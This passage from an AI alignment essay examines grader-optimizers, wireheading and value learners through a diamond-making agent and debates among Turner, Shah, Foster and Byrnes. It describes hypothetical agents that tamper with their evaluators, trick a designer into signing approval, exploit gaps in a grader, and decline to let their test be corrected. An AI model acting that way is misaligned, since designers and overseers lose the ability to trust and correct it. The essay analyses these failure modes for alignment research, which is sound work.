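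Getting the evaluator to refer to the right part of the model is also difficult. A chess program's designer knows the whole environment in advance and can define winning in terms of positions on the board. An agent that has to learn about the physical world starts without a model, so its designer can't write "the number of diamonds in state s" when s doesn't exist yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or measurements, which it matches against structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

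In Plan C, look-alikes match the specification if it describes a hard, clear and brilliant stone. A better model would save Hibbard's man with the pistol, but it would not help the diamond agent, which already knows which stones are diamonds. The problem is that its test also accepts the look-alikes.

The same gap can appear in how the evaluator describes the sensors. A designer may intend the evaluator to score stones in the world, but if its specification fits "whatever makes the counter go up" just as well, the agent has the same preferences as a signal maximizer. Whether an agent belongs to the outcome design therefore depends on what its evaluator responds to, not on how its designer described it.

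### An agent that is unsure of its evaluator

One response to a possibly faulty test is to leave the evaluator open. Dewey's 2011 paper also describes a *value learner*, which is uncertain about which utility function is correct and treats its experience as evidence about the answer. *Value learners & wireheading* summarises the rule. For every possible future history, the agent takes the utility functions that it would consider likely if that history happened, averages their scores for the history, and then weighs the result by how probable the history is given its action. In symbols,

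V(p) = E[ Σ P(U | h) · U(h) | p ], summed over the candidate functions U

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its designer wants real diamonds and 1% sure that any sparkling stone will do. Plan B scores 300 because its stones count in both cases. Plan C scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the agent chooses B, as the designer would have wanted.

The doubt helps here only because it is small enough. If it were 5%, plan C would score 500 and win, because one candidate function assigns far larger scores than the other. A value learner needs a way to put its candidate functions on a common scale, and its choices can depend heavily on that scale.

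The agent's evidence is also open to tampering, because P(U | h) is what the agent would believe at the end of the history, not what it believes now. Suppose it could trick the designer into signing a statement that look-alikes are fine. If the signature would make the agent 90% sure that any sparkling stone will do, the trick followed by plan C scores 9,000. But h includes the agent's own actions. If its rule for weighing evidence accounts for the trick, it learns nothing from the signature, and the plan still scores 100. The agent's protection therefore depends on its standards of evidence. If they are sensible, it is in much the same position as Hibbard's agent with the photograph, since it knows where the new evidence came from.

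This is also close to what Demski means by a stable pointer. People want an agent to use a person's judgements as information about what is valuable, without trying to produce those judgements. Moving the evaluator inside the agent solves this if the designer can write the evaluator down. But if the evaluator has to refer to something in a person, who is part of the environment and can be deceived, the agent needs to care about what the person's answers are evidence for.

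### An agent that wants a high evaluation

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can change what he cares about, making him care either about working hard and behaving well (*value-child*) or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (*evaluation-child*). Evaluation-child has a reason to look for behaviour that his mother would wrongly rate as hard work, and the better he understands her, the better he can do this.

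Turner argues that scoring the future with the present evaluator doesn't solve the problem with evaluation-child, who already does this. He carries a model of his mother in his head and applies it directly to possible futures, just as Demski's agent does with its box. He doesn't need to drug her or forge her signature on a school report. He wants a plan that his model of her rates highly, and a plan can get a high rating by exploiting a gap in her judgement.

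Turner calls such an agent a *grader-optimizer*, an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from some evaluation procedure. The procedure need not physically exist. For example, an agent could aim at plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly if he thought about them for a while. The agent could not bribe Einstein, who is dead, but it could still search for arguments that would have misled him.

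This explains the uncertain entry for plan D in the table. An agent that wants the physical evaluator to display a high number would be willing to tamper with the display. If the agent instead wants a high number from its present evaluator, treated as a fixed mathematical function, tampering is useless and it has to find inputs that the function overrates. Turner's complaint applies to both agents, so it covers exploiting as well as tampering.

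Turner compares two ways of planning free time. One person plans in order to have a lot of fun, while another looks for the plan that seems the most fun, whether or not it would be. The second person would accept a plan that tricks him into expecting a wonderful weekend, but the first would reject it because he wants the weekend itself to be fun.

### The score of a plan and the score of its result

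A comment in the discussion of Turner's posts gives a more exact version of the contrast. When a plan's score comes from a predictor M and a scoring function U, as in the simplest planning agent, one can distinguish between

U(M(p)), the score of the predicted outcome, and U(s), the score of the outcome that actually occurs.

An agent that wants U(s) to be high uses U(M(p)) as its best guess and wants the predictor M to be accurate. An agent that wants U(M(p)) itself to be high doesn't care whether M is accurate, and would exploit M's weaknesses if it understood them.

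The diamond agent could also have a fifth plan, E, which uses an unusual furnace that its world model predicts will yield 50,000 diamonds. The agent knows from experience that nine out of ten such predictions are glitches and that those furnaces produce nothing. It can first run a trial, which uses up ten diamonds, and fall back on plan B, which yields 300, if the furnace fails. Going straight ahead with E yields 5,000 diamonds on average, while running the trial first yields 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 5,260, so an agent that wants diamonds runs the trial.

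An agent that wants a highly rated plan already has one, so it has a reason to skip the trial, which could only lower the rating and probably would. The agent would switch to another plan if that plan seemed likely to make the predictor falsely predict even more diamonds.

Both agents score plans with the same formula, U(M(p)). If they only ranked a fixed list of plans by that score and carried out the winner, both would choose E without trying it first, and an observer could not tell them apart. Turner accepts this, and counts an agent as a grader-optimizer if it aims at the grader's output or if it acts like one in practice by searching every possible plan for the highest score. The difference in aim shows up only when an agent has some control over its own thinking, such as choosing which plans to generate, which predictions to check, or when to stop.

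Someone who considers many plans and chooses the one that seems best may therefore look like a grader-optimizer too, and a commenter asked Turner how wide a search would make a person one. Turner's answer suggests a test, which is whether the person would want an envelope containing the plan they would rate highest of all plans in existence. A grader-optimizer would want the envelope more than anything. A person who cares about the results might be curious about the plan but would not want to read it in order to carry it out, because the plan they would rate highest is very likely to mislead them.

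Value-child can be misled too. One correspondent imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery could make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that this could happen and would be an upward error in the evaluation, but claimed that value-child doesn't go looking for such errors. That is an advantage, but a limited one, because the agent that chose plan C didn't look for a gap in its test either.

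### What an evaluator favours and what an agent aims at

Any agent that chooses by evaluating plans ends up with plans that its evaluator favours. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this does not mean every such agent is after a high score. He distinguishes two situations. In the first, the agent's algorithm lists plans and a grader grades them. In the second, this happens too, but the agent's world model contains a representation of the grader, and the plans that score well are plans for getting that represented grader to give high grades.

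Byrnes thinks the first description fits people almost by definition, since it means little more than that they do what they feel motivated to do. He identifies the grader in people with valence, which Byrnes's *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes as a brain signal that determines whether a thought sticks around. If the thought of opening the window comes with a positive signal, the person may get up and open it, whereas a negative signal makes the thought go away.

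Most people who open a window want fresh air. The second description fits only a hedonist, who thinks about how to have thoughts with very positive valence and does whatever will lead to them.

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes uses the moon to explain how an evaluator can favour something outside the agent. He always gets an impression of coolness when he sees the moon. In his account, his brain's valence function has learned to raise the valence of a thought when the concept of the moon is active in his world model. This makes him like the moon, not want high valence, because the function responds to the concept of the moon and not to the concept of the valence function.

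The diamond agent's behaviour depends on which concept raises its score. It makes stones if the concept is *stones of a certain kind*, but tries to influence its evaluator if the concept is *my evaluator giving a high score*. Both agents do what their evaluators score highly, and both formulas have the form U(M(p)), but U scores a different feature of the predicted future in each. Turner replied to Byrnes that he had expected a disagreement but hadn't found one. Turner was objecting only to agents that aim at a grader's output, not to graders inside an agent.

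Designers may not be able to choose between these agents directly. Turner points out that reward in training shapes what an agent does without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. A network rewarded for touching diamonds might come to want diamonds, the reward, or something else that went along with both. Byrnes sees fairly obvious reasons why a powerful agent that learns a world model and plans with it might start to aim at its own evaluator, since the high score itself is the most reliable common feature of everything the evaluator scores highly. He doesn't think this has to happen.

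### The case that remains

The signal maximizer prefers plan D, while an agent that judges the state of the world with its present evaluator gives D a score of zero. This partly solves the puzzle about tampering. An agent that cares about stones can work out in advance that altering its counter would be a mistake, but an agent that cares about the counter would not be making that mistake.

None of these changes rules out plan C. An agent can have the outcome design, want U(s) and not merely U(M(p)), have no interest in its evaluator's output, and still choose C. A trial would expose the bad furnace in plan E, because E depends on a fault in M, but a trial batch of look-alikes would expose nothing, because any fault in plan C is in U.

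Wanting diamonds directly does not by itself rule out C either. Byrnes observed in another comment on Turner's work that an agent can only value diamonds as it understands them, just as a grader can only assess them as it understands them. If the agent's understanding covers the look-alikes, only the programmer will see choosing them as a loophole.

Another suggestion in the same discussions is that agents evaluate a plan twice, once beforehand and once after carrying it out. Someone may be persuaded that he will like coffee, then drink some and find it disgusting, because he can now judge the actual taste, which he could only guess at before. A diamond agent could be like this if handling the stones triggered some further response. But if it applies the same test both times, it will be as pleased with its stones as it expected to be.

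## Terminal evaluators: the agent's mistake or its designer's

Suppose the diamond agent's evaluator is terminal, so that the agent values any stone that passes the evaluator's test. If a chemist told this agent that the 10,000 stones from plan C are not diamonds, the agent would agree, because its world model already contained their chemistry. It would then make another 10,000, because the chemist's information has no bearing on what it values. Anyone who thinks the agent has made a mistake has to explain what the mistake is, and Rohin Shah argued in comments on Turner's posts that there may not be one.

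### What the error would be about

Turner had objected to grader-optimizers partly because they seemed to work against themselves. Charles Foster took this to mean that even an agent with bad goals should, on reflection, give up grader-optimization because it harms the agent's own interests. Shah disagreed, for reasons that depend on whether the agent ever thinks about its evaluator.

Some agents only predict outcomes, score them and act on the best score. To conclude that its evaluator was mistaken, such an agent would need some part that judged the evaluator by another standard, and an agent need not have one. Shah called it a "type error" to talk of errors in this kind of agent's evaluator, using a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a piece of text. "What exactly are you measuring the errors with respect to?" he asked.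 In Hebbar's framework, the errors could be measured against an idealised utility function that the agent is committed to, but this agent has no such commitment. A critic could measure them against the designer's wishes, but would then no longer be claiming that the agent works against itself. Shah's example was AIXI, whose reward comes from outside it. He did not think AIXI would serve its own interests better by giving up the pursuit of high reward.

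Shah agreed that an agent that thinks about its evaluator can make errors and will want to avoid them, but he thought this was as true of grader-optimizers as of the agents Turner preferred. He imagined an AI that wants diamonds and discovers a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so it has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. One could describe this AI as both searching for errors in its concept of a diamond and defending the concept against that search.

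Foster accepted the point about unreflective agents, writing, "I claimed too much there." He had been picturing a grader that first predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them. Such a grader can be wrong about the consequences, but from the agent's perspective it can't be wrong about the scores.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner also uses the phrase "type error", but he applies it to the idea of maximising a value. On his account, someone's liking for candy influences what they decide in certain situations. It need not give plans a numerical rating, or even rank them, so there may be no quantity to maximise. Shah accepts that the agent has a score but denies that the score can be wrong, whereas Turner doubts that people have such a score. If Turner is right, the puzzle in its original form doesn't arise for people, because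 no plan counts as the top-scoring one, but it still arises for any machine that has a scoring function.

Shah's condition also needs a qualification, because an evaluator can be an estimate even if the agent never reflects on it. A chess program doesn't reflect on the score it gives a position. But if it adjusts its scores to match the results of its games, those results are the standard for whether a score was right, and the program overrated any position that it scored as a sure win and went on to lose. Shah's argument therefore works for unreflective agents with terminal evaluators, but an agent's lack of reflection isn't enough to show that its evaluator is terminal.

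### Bill and the counterfeiter

Turner ended one of his posts with a quiz that asks whether a man named Bill is a grader-optimizer in each of two scenarios. In the first, Bill finds the windows of his workshop shattered and his diamonds gone, and he thinks only briefly about what to do because he would lose more diamonds by thinking longer. In the second, all Bill has ever wanted is to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and he doesn't care how he comes to believe it. As a child he imagined plans such as going to school and also having tons of diamonds, which at first tricked him into thinking that he had found a way to get them. Later he studied psychology and neuroscience to delude himself better. Only the second Bill fits Turner's definition of a grader-optimizer.

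Shah asked what exactly was wrong with this Bill's desire and wrote, "Seems like a perfectly coherent goal to me." Bill seems to be cheating himself only if we assume that he wanted diamonds, and he didn't.

If Bill succeeds, he will be mistaken about owning diamonds, but his plan to produce that belief will have worked. He would also have to forget the plan, because remembering that he hypnotised himself into the belief would give him good reason to doubt it. This makes the plan seem self-defeating and hard to carry out, but it doesn't make the goal incoherent.

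Bill can still make mistakes by his own standard. Shah imagines him worrying that if he puts electrodes in his brain, the person who feels the accomplishment won't really be him. A careful Bill would study neuroscience and consciousness before taking the risk. This research would give him no reason to find diamonds.

Another example, which involves no self-deception, comes from an online discussion about whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems must withstand adversarial pressure. One participant described two ways an agent that wants a million dollars might be said to fool itself. It could tamper with its mind or senses so that it seemed to have the money, but its present evaluator would reject that plan, just as an evaluator that scores stones rejects plan D. Or it could print counterfeit notes. If flawed training had given it an evaluator that rates counterfeit notes as highly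 as real ones, the agent would be "perfectly satisfied with itself". Its trainers would be disappointed, but the participant regarded that as their problem.

The other main participant doubted that such an agent would print money, because training would have taught its planner the steps for earning money, and counterfeiting takes different steps. The agent would also need a world model that recognised counterfeits and an evaluator that ignored the difference, which seemed an odd combination. The first participant replied that an agent clever enough to think of opening a printing shop would think of counterfeiting too. This dispute is about how often such agents would arise, and it doesn't settle whether one that did print money would be making a mistake.

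The same participant offered a human parallel. Someone who cares about saving lives might decide that people could live on as computer simulations, and start helping them freeze their heads for later uploading. His concern for others evolved among people with bodies and genes, and the uploaded people would have no genes. By the standard of what natural selection favoured, his plan is a bizarre exploit of that concern, but few people would think this gives him a reason to stop. A friend might tell him that a simulation of a person isn't really that person, which is a much better objection because it appeals to something he himself cares about.

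Money is a slightly awkward example because most people want it for what it buys. If the agent printed its million dollars to buy a factory and the seller refused the notes, the agent would have failed by its own standard. The example works only if the agent values the notes themselves.

### Mistakes that a terminal evaluator leaves open

An agent with a terminal evaluator can still choose badly by its own standard if it predicts an outcome wrongly. The agent may expect 10,000 look-alikes from plan C and get 6,000 because the moulds crack. If it wants actual stones, it has reason to wish it had predicted better. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that compares many plans will also tend to choose one whose outcome its world model overstates, even if its evaluator scores every outcome correctly by definition. It can therefore exploit its own world model by mistake even though it can't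 exploit its own values.

The agent can also miscalculate a score. Suppose its evaluator counts stones with a counter that returns to 0 after 65,535. A plan to make 70,000 smaller look-alikes then scores only 4,464, so the agent makes the 10,000 from plan C instead.

An agent can choose something that later defeats its own aims. In Foster's example, an agent that wants diamonds might reason that a purity of 99.9% may satisfy its present concept of a diamond, but that if it relaxes the concept today, it may eventually fill the universe with things it would now consider clearly not diamonds. An agent could drift this way without intending to. Suppose its test demands 99.9% purity but shifts slightly towards the stones it handles, so that each batch lets the next be 0.1 percentage points less pure. After fifty batches, it accepts stones that are 94.9% pure. Nothing has gone wrong by its final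 test, but its factories are now producing stones that are worthless by its original one. The agent might have foreseen this at the start and guarded against it.

None of these errors explains why plan C looks wrong, because in the original case the agent makes none of them.

### The function and the circuit

The odometer example assumes there is a correct score, which the counter got wrong. Whether there is one depends on what the agent's values are. They might be an abstract function from outcomes to numbers, which a circuit inside the agent is supposed to compute, or they might be whatever that circuit returns.

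Suppose the evaluator counts the stones that pass the test and subtracts any the agent owes. A counter that starts again at 0 after 65,535 will also turn −1 into 65,535. Two new plans, F and G, then produce very different results under the two readings.

| Plan | Correct value of the function | Number the circuit returns |
|---|---|---|
| C: Make 10,000 look-alikes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| F: Make 70,000 smaller look-alikes | 70,000 | 4,464 |
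| G: Sell one stone more than the agent owns | −1 | 65,535 |

If the agent values what the function measures, F is the best plan, and choosing G is a mistake that would leave the agent one stone in debt because of a fault in its arithmetic. This is a clear case of self-exploitation, and it can happen to an agent whose function has no further purpose. If the agent values whatever the circuit returns, G is the best plan and nothing has gone wrong.

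On the function reading, the function determines what the agent values, but the circuit only estimates the function. The estimate can differ from the function's value just as a score can differ from a plan's worth, so a wide search will tend to find plans like G.

Turner usually has the function in mind when he writes about grader-optimizers, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't assume the agent wants the grader's literal physical output. But it can be hard to tell which outputs count as faults. In his story about evaluation-child, the child's model of his mother normally gives single-digit ratings, but he finds that scribbling runes on a blackboard and tilting his head at a particular angle makes it return 10 million. That output looks like a crash, but it is correct if the function the child cares about is defined as whatever his model of her returns.

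The circuit alone can't show which reading is right, because everything it does fits both a stone counter that fails above 65,535 and a device that correctly computes a count that starts again after 65,535. The designer's blueprint would favour the first description, but relying on the blueprint means judging the agent by the designer's intention again.

The agent's own conduct may be better evidence. If it calculates every score three times and goes with the majority, it treats a single calculation as fallible. So if a stray particle flips a bit in one of them, that calculation is wrong by the agent's own standard. But all three calculations would make the same mistake about plan G. To show that it considers 65,535 a wrong answer for G, the agent would have to do something like occasionally count the stones on paper and trust the paper over the counter.

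A defender of the circuit reading could say that the agent's values are whatever the circuit returns *when it is working properly*. This would exclude the stray particle, but something must then determine what "working properly" means, and the candidates are again the blueprint and the agent's own conduct.

An agent that checks its arithmetic is already thinking about its evaluator a little, so Shah's argument doesn't cover the arithmetic. The argument may still cover the test itself. If the agent's values are the function "number of stones that pass the test", then the function and the circuit both give plan C a score of 10,000.

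### The designer's complaint

The designer still has 10,000 worthless stones. Turner hoped to avoid such results by building agents that want diamonds themselves, not a grader's verdict on diamonds. Byrnes replied that the programmer could still be disappointed, because Turner's agent can only want diamonds as it understands them. If its understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer will see an AI that looked for a loophole and found one, just as with a grader that misunderstands diamonds. Byrnes wrote that "the conflict is still there" and that Turner's agent seems free of it only because one can describe the agent without mentioning the programmer.

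Byrnes's point is a reason to doubt that Turner's design removes the problem. But it doesn't support the claim that plan C is the agent's own mistake, since two parties can conflict even when each does exactly what it wants.

Turner also appealed to a design rule. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, proposes designing an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. For example, if the AI has an off-switch, its designers should start by asking how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to post armed guards around it.

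Turner applied the rule to the parts of a single system. In the designs he was criticising, an "actor" looks for plans that will get high grades, including plans that trick the grader, so the system spends computing power both on tricking the grader and on preventing it from being tricked. He quoted a passage comparing this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside it to cool the toast. He objected similarly to an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest score. If he did this himself, he argued, he would have to consider the most terrifying ideas possible and make sure he rated none of them unusually highly.

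A system like this can, in a sense, work against itself, but only if it has two parts with different aims. If the grader is trying to find plans that make diamonds and the actor is trying to get high grades, the actor can succeed in a way that makes the grader fail. The diamond agent in plan C has only one aim, and its evaluator is a simple test with no aim of its own, so its search isn't working against its test. Arbital's rule, as stated, is about operators and their AI, so the agent may well violate it. But the rule is advice to designers, and violating it doesn't show that the agent has gone wrong by its own standard.

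### One difficulty or two

Shah and Foster then argued about whether designers should prefer a grader-optimizer or a *values-executor*, their term for an agent that cares directly about something such as making diamonds. Foster separated how the finished agent should think from how to produce an agent that thinks that way, and he defended Turner for criticising only how grader-optimizers think. Shah replied that a fair comparison has to include how hard each agent is to produce, because designers can instil the wrong values just as they can choose a faulty grader.

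Shah then applied Turner's criticism to values-executors. People try to make a grader-optimizer's grader robust while the AI looks for ways to fool it. Similarly, they try to make a values-executor's values match their own while the AI looks for plans that score highly on its values, including plans that score badly on theirs. Shah thought some version of this problem was unavoidable whenever one party acts on behalf of another.

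Foster objected that a values-executor isn't looking for the gap between its values and people's. It has no special preference for plans that people would hate and no reason to widen the gap, and it would want to protect its values from drifting. Shah rewrote Foster's paragraph to describe a grader-optimizer, replacing the AI's values with evaluations of diamonds, and asked which sentence had become false. The new version seems about as plausible as the old one. Foster's defense was that the values-executor is indifferent to a standard outside its own aims, but this is true of any agent with a terminal aim, including Bill.

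Foster said there was still a difference, because a grader-optimizer would want to manipulate its grader even if everything went according to plan. Shah answered that if everything went according to plan, the grader would be perfect and the AI couldn't manipulate it. They meant different things by the plan, so Foster set out his in detail.

He started from the idea that the most important thing about an agent is what its decisions ultimately depend on. He used the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. If someone moves the coin, an agent whose decisions depend on the coin's location will still go to it, but one whose decisions depend on its distance from the right-hand corner will not. Designers therefore want an agent that makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

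Foster then supposed that designers could make an agent's decisions depend on whatever they chose. If they chose "Will this produce diamonds?", the agent would be a values-executor and the designers would be finished. The agent might still make mistakes, such as buying cubic zirconia from a swindler, but it would try to get better at recognising diamonds because that would help it make more. If they chose "Will the grader rate this highly?", the agent would be a grader-optimizer, and the designers would also need a grader that it couldn't fool with any plan it could think of.

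Another participant had expressed the same thought as a sum. Let i be the difficulty of instilling a goal and e the difficulty of evaluating plans reliably. Building a values-executor then has difficulty i, and building a grader-optimizer has difficulty i + e, which is larger if e is positive.

Shah thought that e would be close to zero for anyone who had already solved i, because he saw both as "shadows" of one underlying difficulty, evaluating an AI's plans accurately. He argued that trainers who can't tell good plans from bad ones will sometimes reward the wrong thing. They might reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds and end up with an AI that wants pictures, or reward the thought of making pretty, transparent rocks and end up with an AI that covers the universe in quartz. Instilling the right values therefore requires accurate evaluation, and anyone who can evaluate plans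 accurately already has a reliable grader. So whoever can build a good values-executor could also build a good grader-optimizer.

Shah called this argument "very loose" and pointed out its main weakness himself, which is that an 80% solution to the evaluation problem might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer might need one that was more than 99% reliable.

This difference could be large. Suppose trainers misjudge one plan in a hundred. If their mistakes are random, most of their rewards still go to real diamonds, and the effects of the others may mostly cancel out. But a grader-optimizer that considers 1,000 plans will find about ten that the trainers would misjudge, and it needs only one that they overrate. Shah's argument is stronger if the mistakes are systematic, because trainers who keep mistaking pictures for diamonds may instil a liking for pictures too.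 The exchange doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common.

In his replies to Shah, Turner also thought a values-executor could tolerate imperfections better. He imagined having a value that controlled all his decisions whenever he saw a certain QR code but was otherwise inactive. In the long run, his life would probably turn out much the same. Elsewhere he compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expected both to make diamonds if they became superintelligent, unlike an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making. Shah agreed that removing one piece of a value needn't destroy it, but he worried that trainers would instil a different value altogether, such as a liking for pictures, and that the AI would then pursue it with all its abilities.

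Foster came to accept that there was one deeper difficulty, though he would have described it as understanding the reasons behind an AI's decisions. If trainers could see those reasons, they could avoid reinforcing the wrong ones, even when the AI's plans were too complicated to check. Shah said this would count as what he meant by accurate evaluation. Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, though he still favoured values-executors on balance. Shah wrote that they had "basically converged".

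They still disagreed about what to do with such an understanding. Foster pointed out that people could use it to catch a grader-optimizer that was cheating, but the AI wouldn't want the restraint to last, so people would have to keep maintaining it. He didn't see why they wouldn't use the same understanding to give the AI the right values. Shah replied that people don't know exactly which values they want it to have, and might prefer an AI that helps them work this out. A grader can leave a question open, for instance by giving its highest rating to a plan that would help people decide whether they want diamonds or sapphires. If he had to choose between the two designs for such tasks, he would choose grader-optimizers.

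### A coherent agent may still be unsafe

Shah has the better case about coherence. Bill's goal is strange but not contradictory, and Foster withdrew his claim that grader-optimizers work against their own interests in the general unreflective case. Turner said he had meant that the combined system of human and AI works at cross purposes. That may be a good reason not to build the AI, but it leaves open whether the AI itself has made a mistake. If the diamond agent's evaluator is terminal, and the agent's predictions and calculations are correct, plan C is not the agent's mistake.

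This tells us very little about safety. A coherent agent can do a great deal of harm, and Shah never claimed the two designs were the same. Foster's count shows that designers of a grader-optimizer have an extra condition to meet, but not how much harder this makes their job. Shah gives a reason to think the extra work might be small, but not strong evidence. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an AI of comparable intelligence. If he is right, grader-optimizers have a serious problem, whether or not they are coherent.

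A coherent agent may also have no reason to help its designer fix the evaluator. Shah suggested that a grader-optimizer would help if its grader gave high scores to plans that made the grader more robust. He thought the combined system could then be said to be trying to avoid errors, just as a company can try to make money even if most of its employees aren't trying to make money for it. Foster replied that at least one such plan would have to score higher than every plan that tricks the grader. Shah agreed but wasn't sure that this affected their disagreement.

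The diamond agent is far from meeting this condition. Suppose it could ask a jeweller to correct its test, after which it would make 300 synthetic diamonds. Its present test gives that plan a score of 300 and plan C a score of 10,000, so the agent doesn't ask the jeweller.

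## What could make an evaluator answer to deeper values

The diamond agent doesn't consult the jeweller because its evaluator is terminal. If its scores were estimates of how many diamonds a plan would yield, the same agent would have a reason to consult him, even with the same gap in its test. So far this difference has only been assumed, but something about the agent has to make it true. Labelling the output "estimated diamonds" isn't enough, because a programmer could do that without changing anything the agent does.

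### Dispositions to answer and dispositions to err

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. The sceptic claims that she should have answered 5, because what she always meant by "plus" was another function, *quus*:

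x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every answer she has given fits both functions. Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that the assumption about 57 is harmless, because there must be some number she has never reached. The sceptic wants to know which fact about her makes "plus" mean addition, and he doesn't question her arithmetic or memory.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides this challenge into two demands. The fact must settle which rule she was following, and it must show how she *ought* to answer new questions, not just predict how she will.

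Suppose that every stone the diamond agent has handled came from a mine, and that every one that passed its test was a diamond. "This agent values diamonds" and "this agent values stones that pass the test" then fit its whole history equally well. The two descriptions first imply different values when the agent encounters a factory stone, and the values they imply for plan C differ by 10,000.

The obvious reply to Kripke's sceptic is that the woman is disposed to answer 125, not 5. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, lists Kripke's three objections: people's dispositions don't cover every possible question, a disposition describes what someone will do but not what she should do, and people are disposed to make mistakes.

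The objection about mistakes matters most here. Some people forget to carry when they add, and such a person would answer 115. We would say that she means addition and is bad at it. But if her dispositions settle what she means, then 115 is the right answer by her rule, and she is computing a different function perfectly. To say that she made a mistake, we need some fact beyond the dispositions themselves that separates the good ones from the bad ones.

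The sceptic about self-exploitation assumes that an agent's values are whatever its evaluator scores highly. This is a dispositional theory of values, and it wrongly treats every tendency to overrate something as a liking for that thing.

Defenders of dispositions argue that a person may be disposed to add even though tiredness or carelessness sometimes interferes, just as salt is soluble even though it won't dissolve in saturated water. But they have to say what counts as interference, and defining it as whatever makes her give the wrong sum assumes what they are trying to show. A chemist can describe saturated water without mentioning whether salt dissolves in it. A similar description is hard to find for plan C, because the agent isn't tired and its test runs exactly as it always has. We could call the gap in the test an interference only if we already knew that the agent values diamonds.

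Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles what anyone means. If the same goes for values, no fact settles whether the agent values diamonds or stones that pass the test. The argument therefore doesn't favour the sceptic about self-exploitation, whose claim that an evaluator is terminal needs support just as much as the claim that it is an estimate.

Kripke's Wittgenstein falls back on the view that we may say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. People could likewise say that the agent values diamonds because it usually picks the stones they would pick, and call C a lapse. That gives them a way of talking about the agent, but they supply the standard, much as the designer does when complaining.

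### Whether a standard must allow failure

The woman who forgets to carry breaks the rules of addition, but an agent with a terminal evaluator can't break its evaluator's rules in the same way, at least in the scores it gives to outcomes. Some philosophers would conclude that the evaluator sets no standard for those scores. Christine Korsgaard wrote in 1997 that "imperatives are addressed to beings who may follow them or not". On this view, a principle that someone can't violate isn't a norm for her, just as the law of gravity isn't a norm for an apple.

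If she is right, her argument also undermines the sceptic's claim that plan C *meets* the agent's standard. If the agent can't score an outcome wrongly, it can't score one rightly either, and 10,000 is only the number its evaluator produces. The agent could still violate the principle "carry out the plan that scores highest", for example by miscalculating, but it could not violate "score outcomes as your evaluator scores them".

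How much this proves depends on what "can violate" means. Douglas Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) distinguishes several readings of the requirement, and Fix's *The Error Condition* sets out three of them. On the logical reading, a principle binds an agent only if some possible agent could violate it. On the weak reading, the agent itself must be able to violate it, for whatever reason. On the strong reading, the agent must be able to violate it through a fault in its practical reasoning rather than a mistaken belief.

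| Agent | Logical reading | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never miscounts | Binds | Doesn't bind | Doesn't bind |
| Miscounts only when it has a false belief | Binds | Binds | Doesn't bind |
| Can miscount when all its beliefs are true | Binds | Binds | Binds |

If C is a mistake, the diamond agent belongs in the last row. It knows the chemistry of the look-alikes and counts them anyway.

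Lavin argued against the strong reading. If the abilities to follow a principle and to violate it are equally part of being an agent, it is hard to see why an agent is committed to following it. The strong reading also implies that a perfectly rational being, which only ever acts correctly, would be subject to no principles. Fix thinks these points count against the weak reading too.

The logical reading seems better for evaluators. Suppose engineers repair the gaps in a diamond test one at a time until none remain. On the other two readings, the principle of counting correctly would stop applying to the agent once the last gap was repaired. It makes more sense to say that the agent still estimates the number of diamonds and now does so perfectly. So the fact that an agent has never made an error is no evidence that its evaluator is terminal.

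Fix himself thinks that an error is a defective exercise of an ability, and that the ability sets the standard. In his example, someone given 36 and 18 who answers 2 is right if she is dividing and wrong if she is adding. The agent's 10,000 is likewise right if the agent is counting sparkling stones and wrong if it is counting diamonds, so we still need to know which it is doing. Fix also holds that only living things have abilities in this sense. If so, no machine could make a mistake by a standard of its own. The four proposals that follow don't require the agent to be alive.

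### What the agent would judge under better conditions

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about the foundations of AI, wrote in a comment that he can guard against plans that would fool him by adjusting how widely he searches or by trying to improve his evaluation. Vivek Hebbar asked, "Improve it with respect to what?", and offered an answer.

In Hebbar's framework, the standard is an idealised utility function, U_ideal, which the evaluator roughly approximates. The agent can use the evaluator to assess a plan about planning, such as "search widely and take whatever scores highest". Because the agent knows how its evaluator works, it expects some plans to score very high on the evaluator but low on U_ideal. It concludes that the wide search would turn out badly by U_ideal, so it gives that plan a low score. The agent would also gladly replace its evaluator with one it believed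 was closer to U_ideal. Both moves make sense only because the evaluator is an approximation of U_ideal.

Hebbar's example of an ideal was coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Philosophers had proposed similar accounts of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's article *Moral Realism* (1986), a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. If Lonnie had full information and were thinking clearly, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead, and Railton takes this to show where Lonnie's real interest lies. David Lewis held in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as possible.

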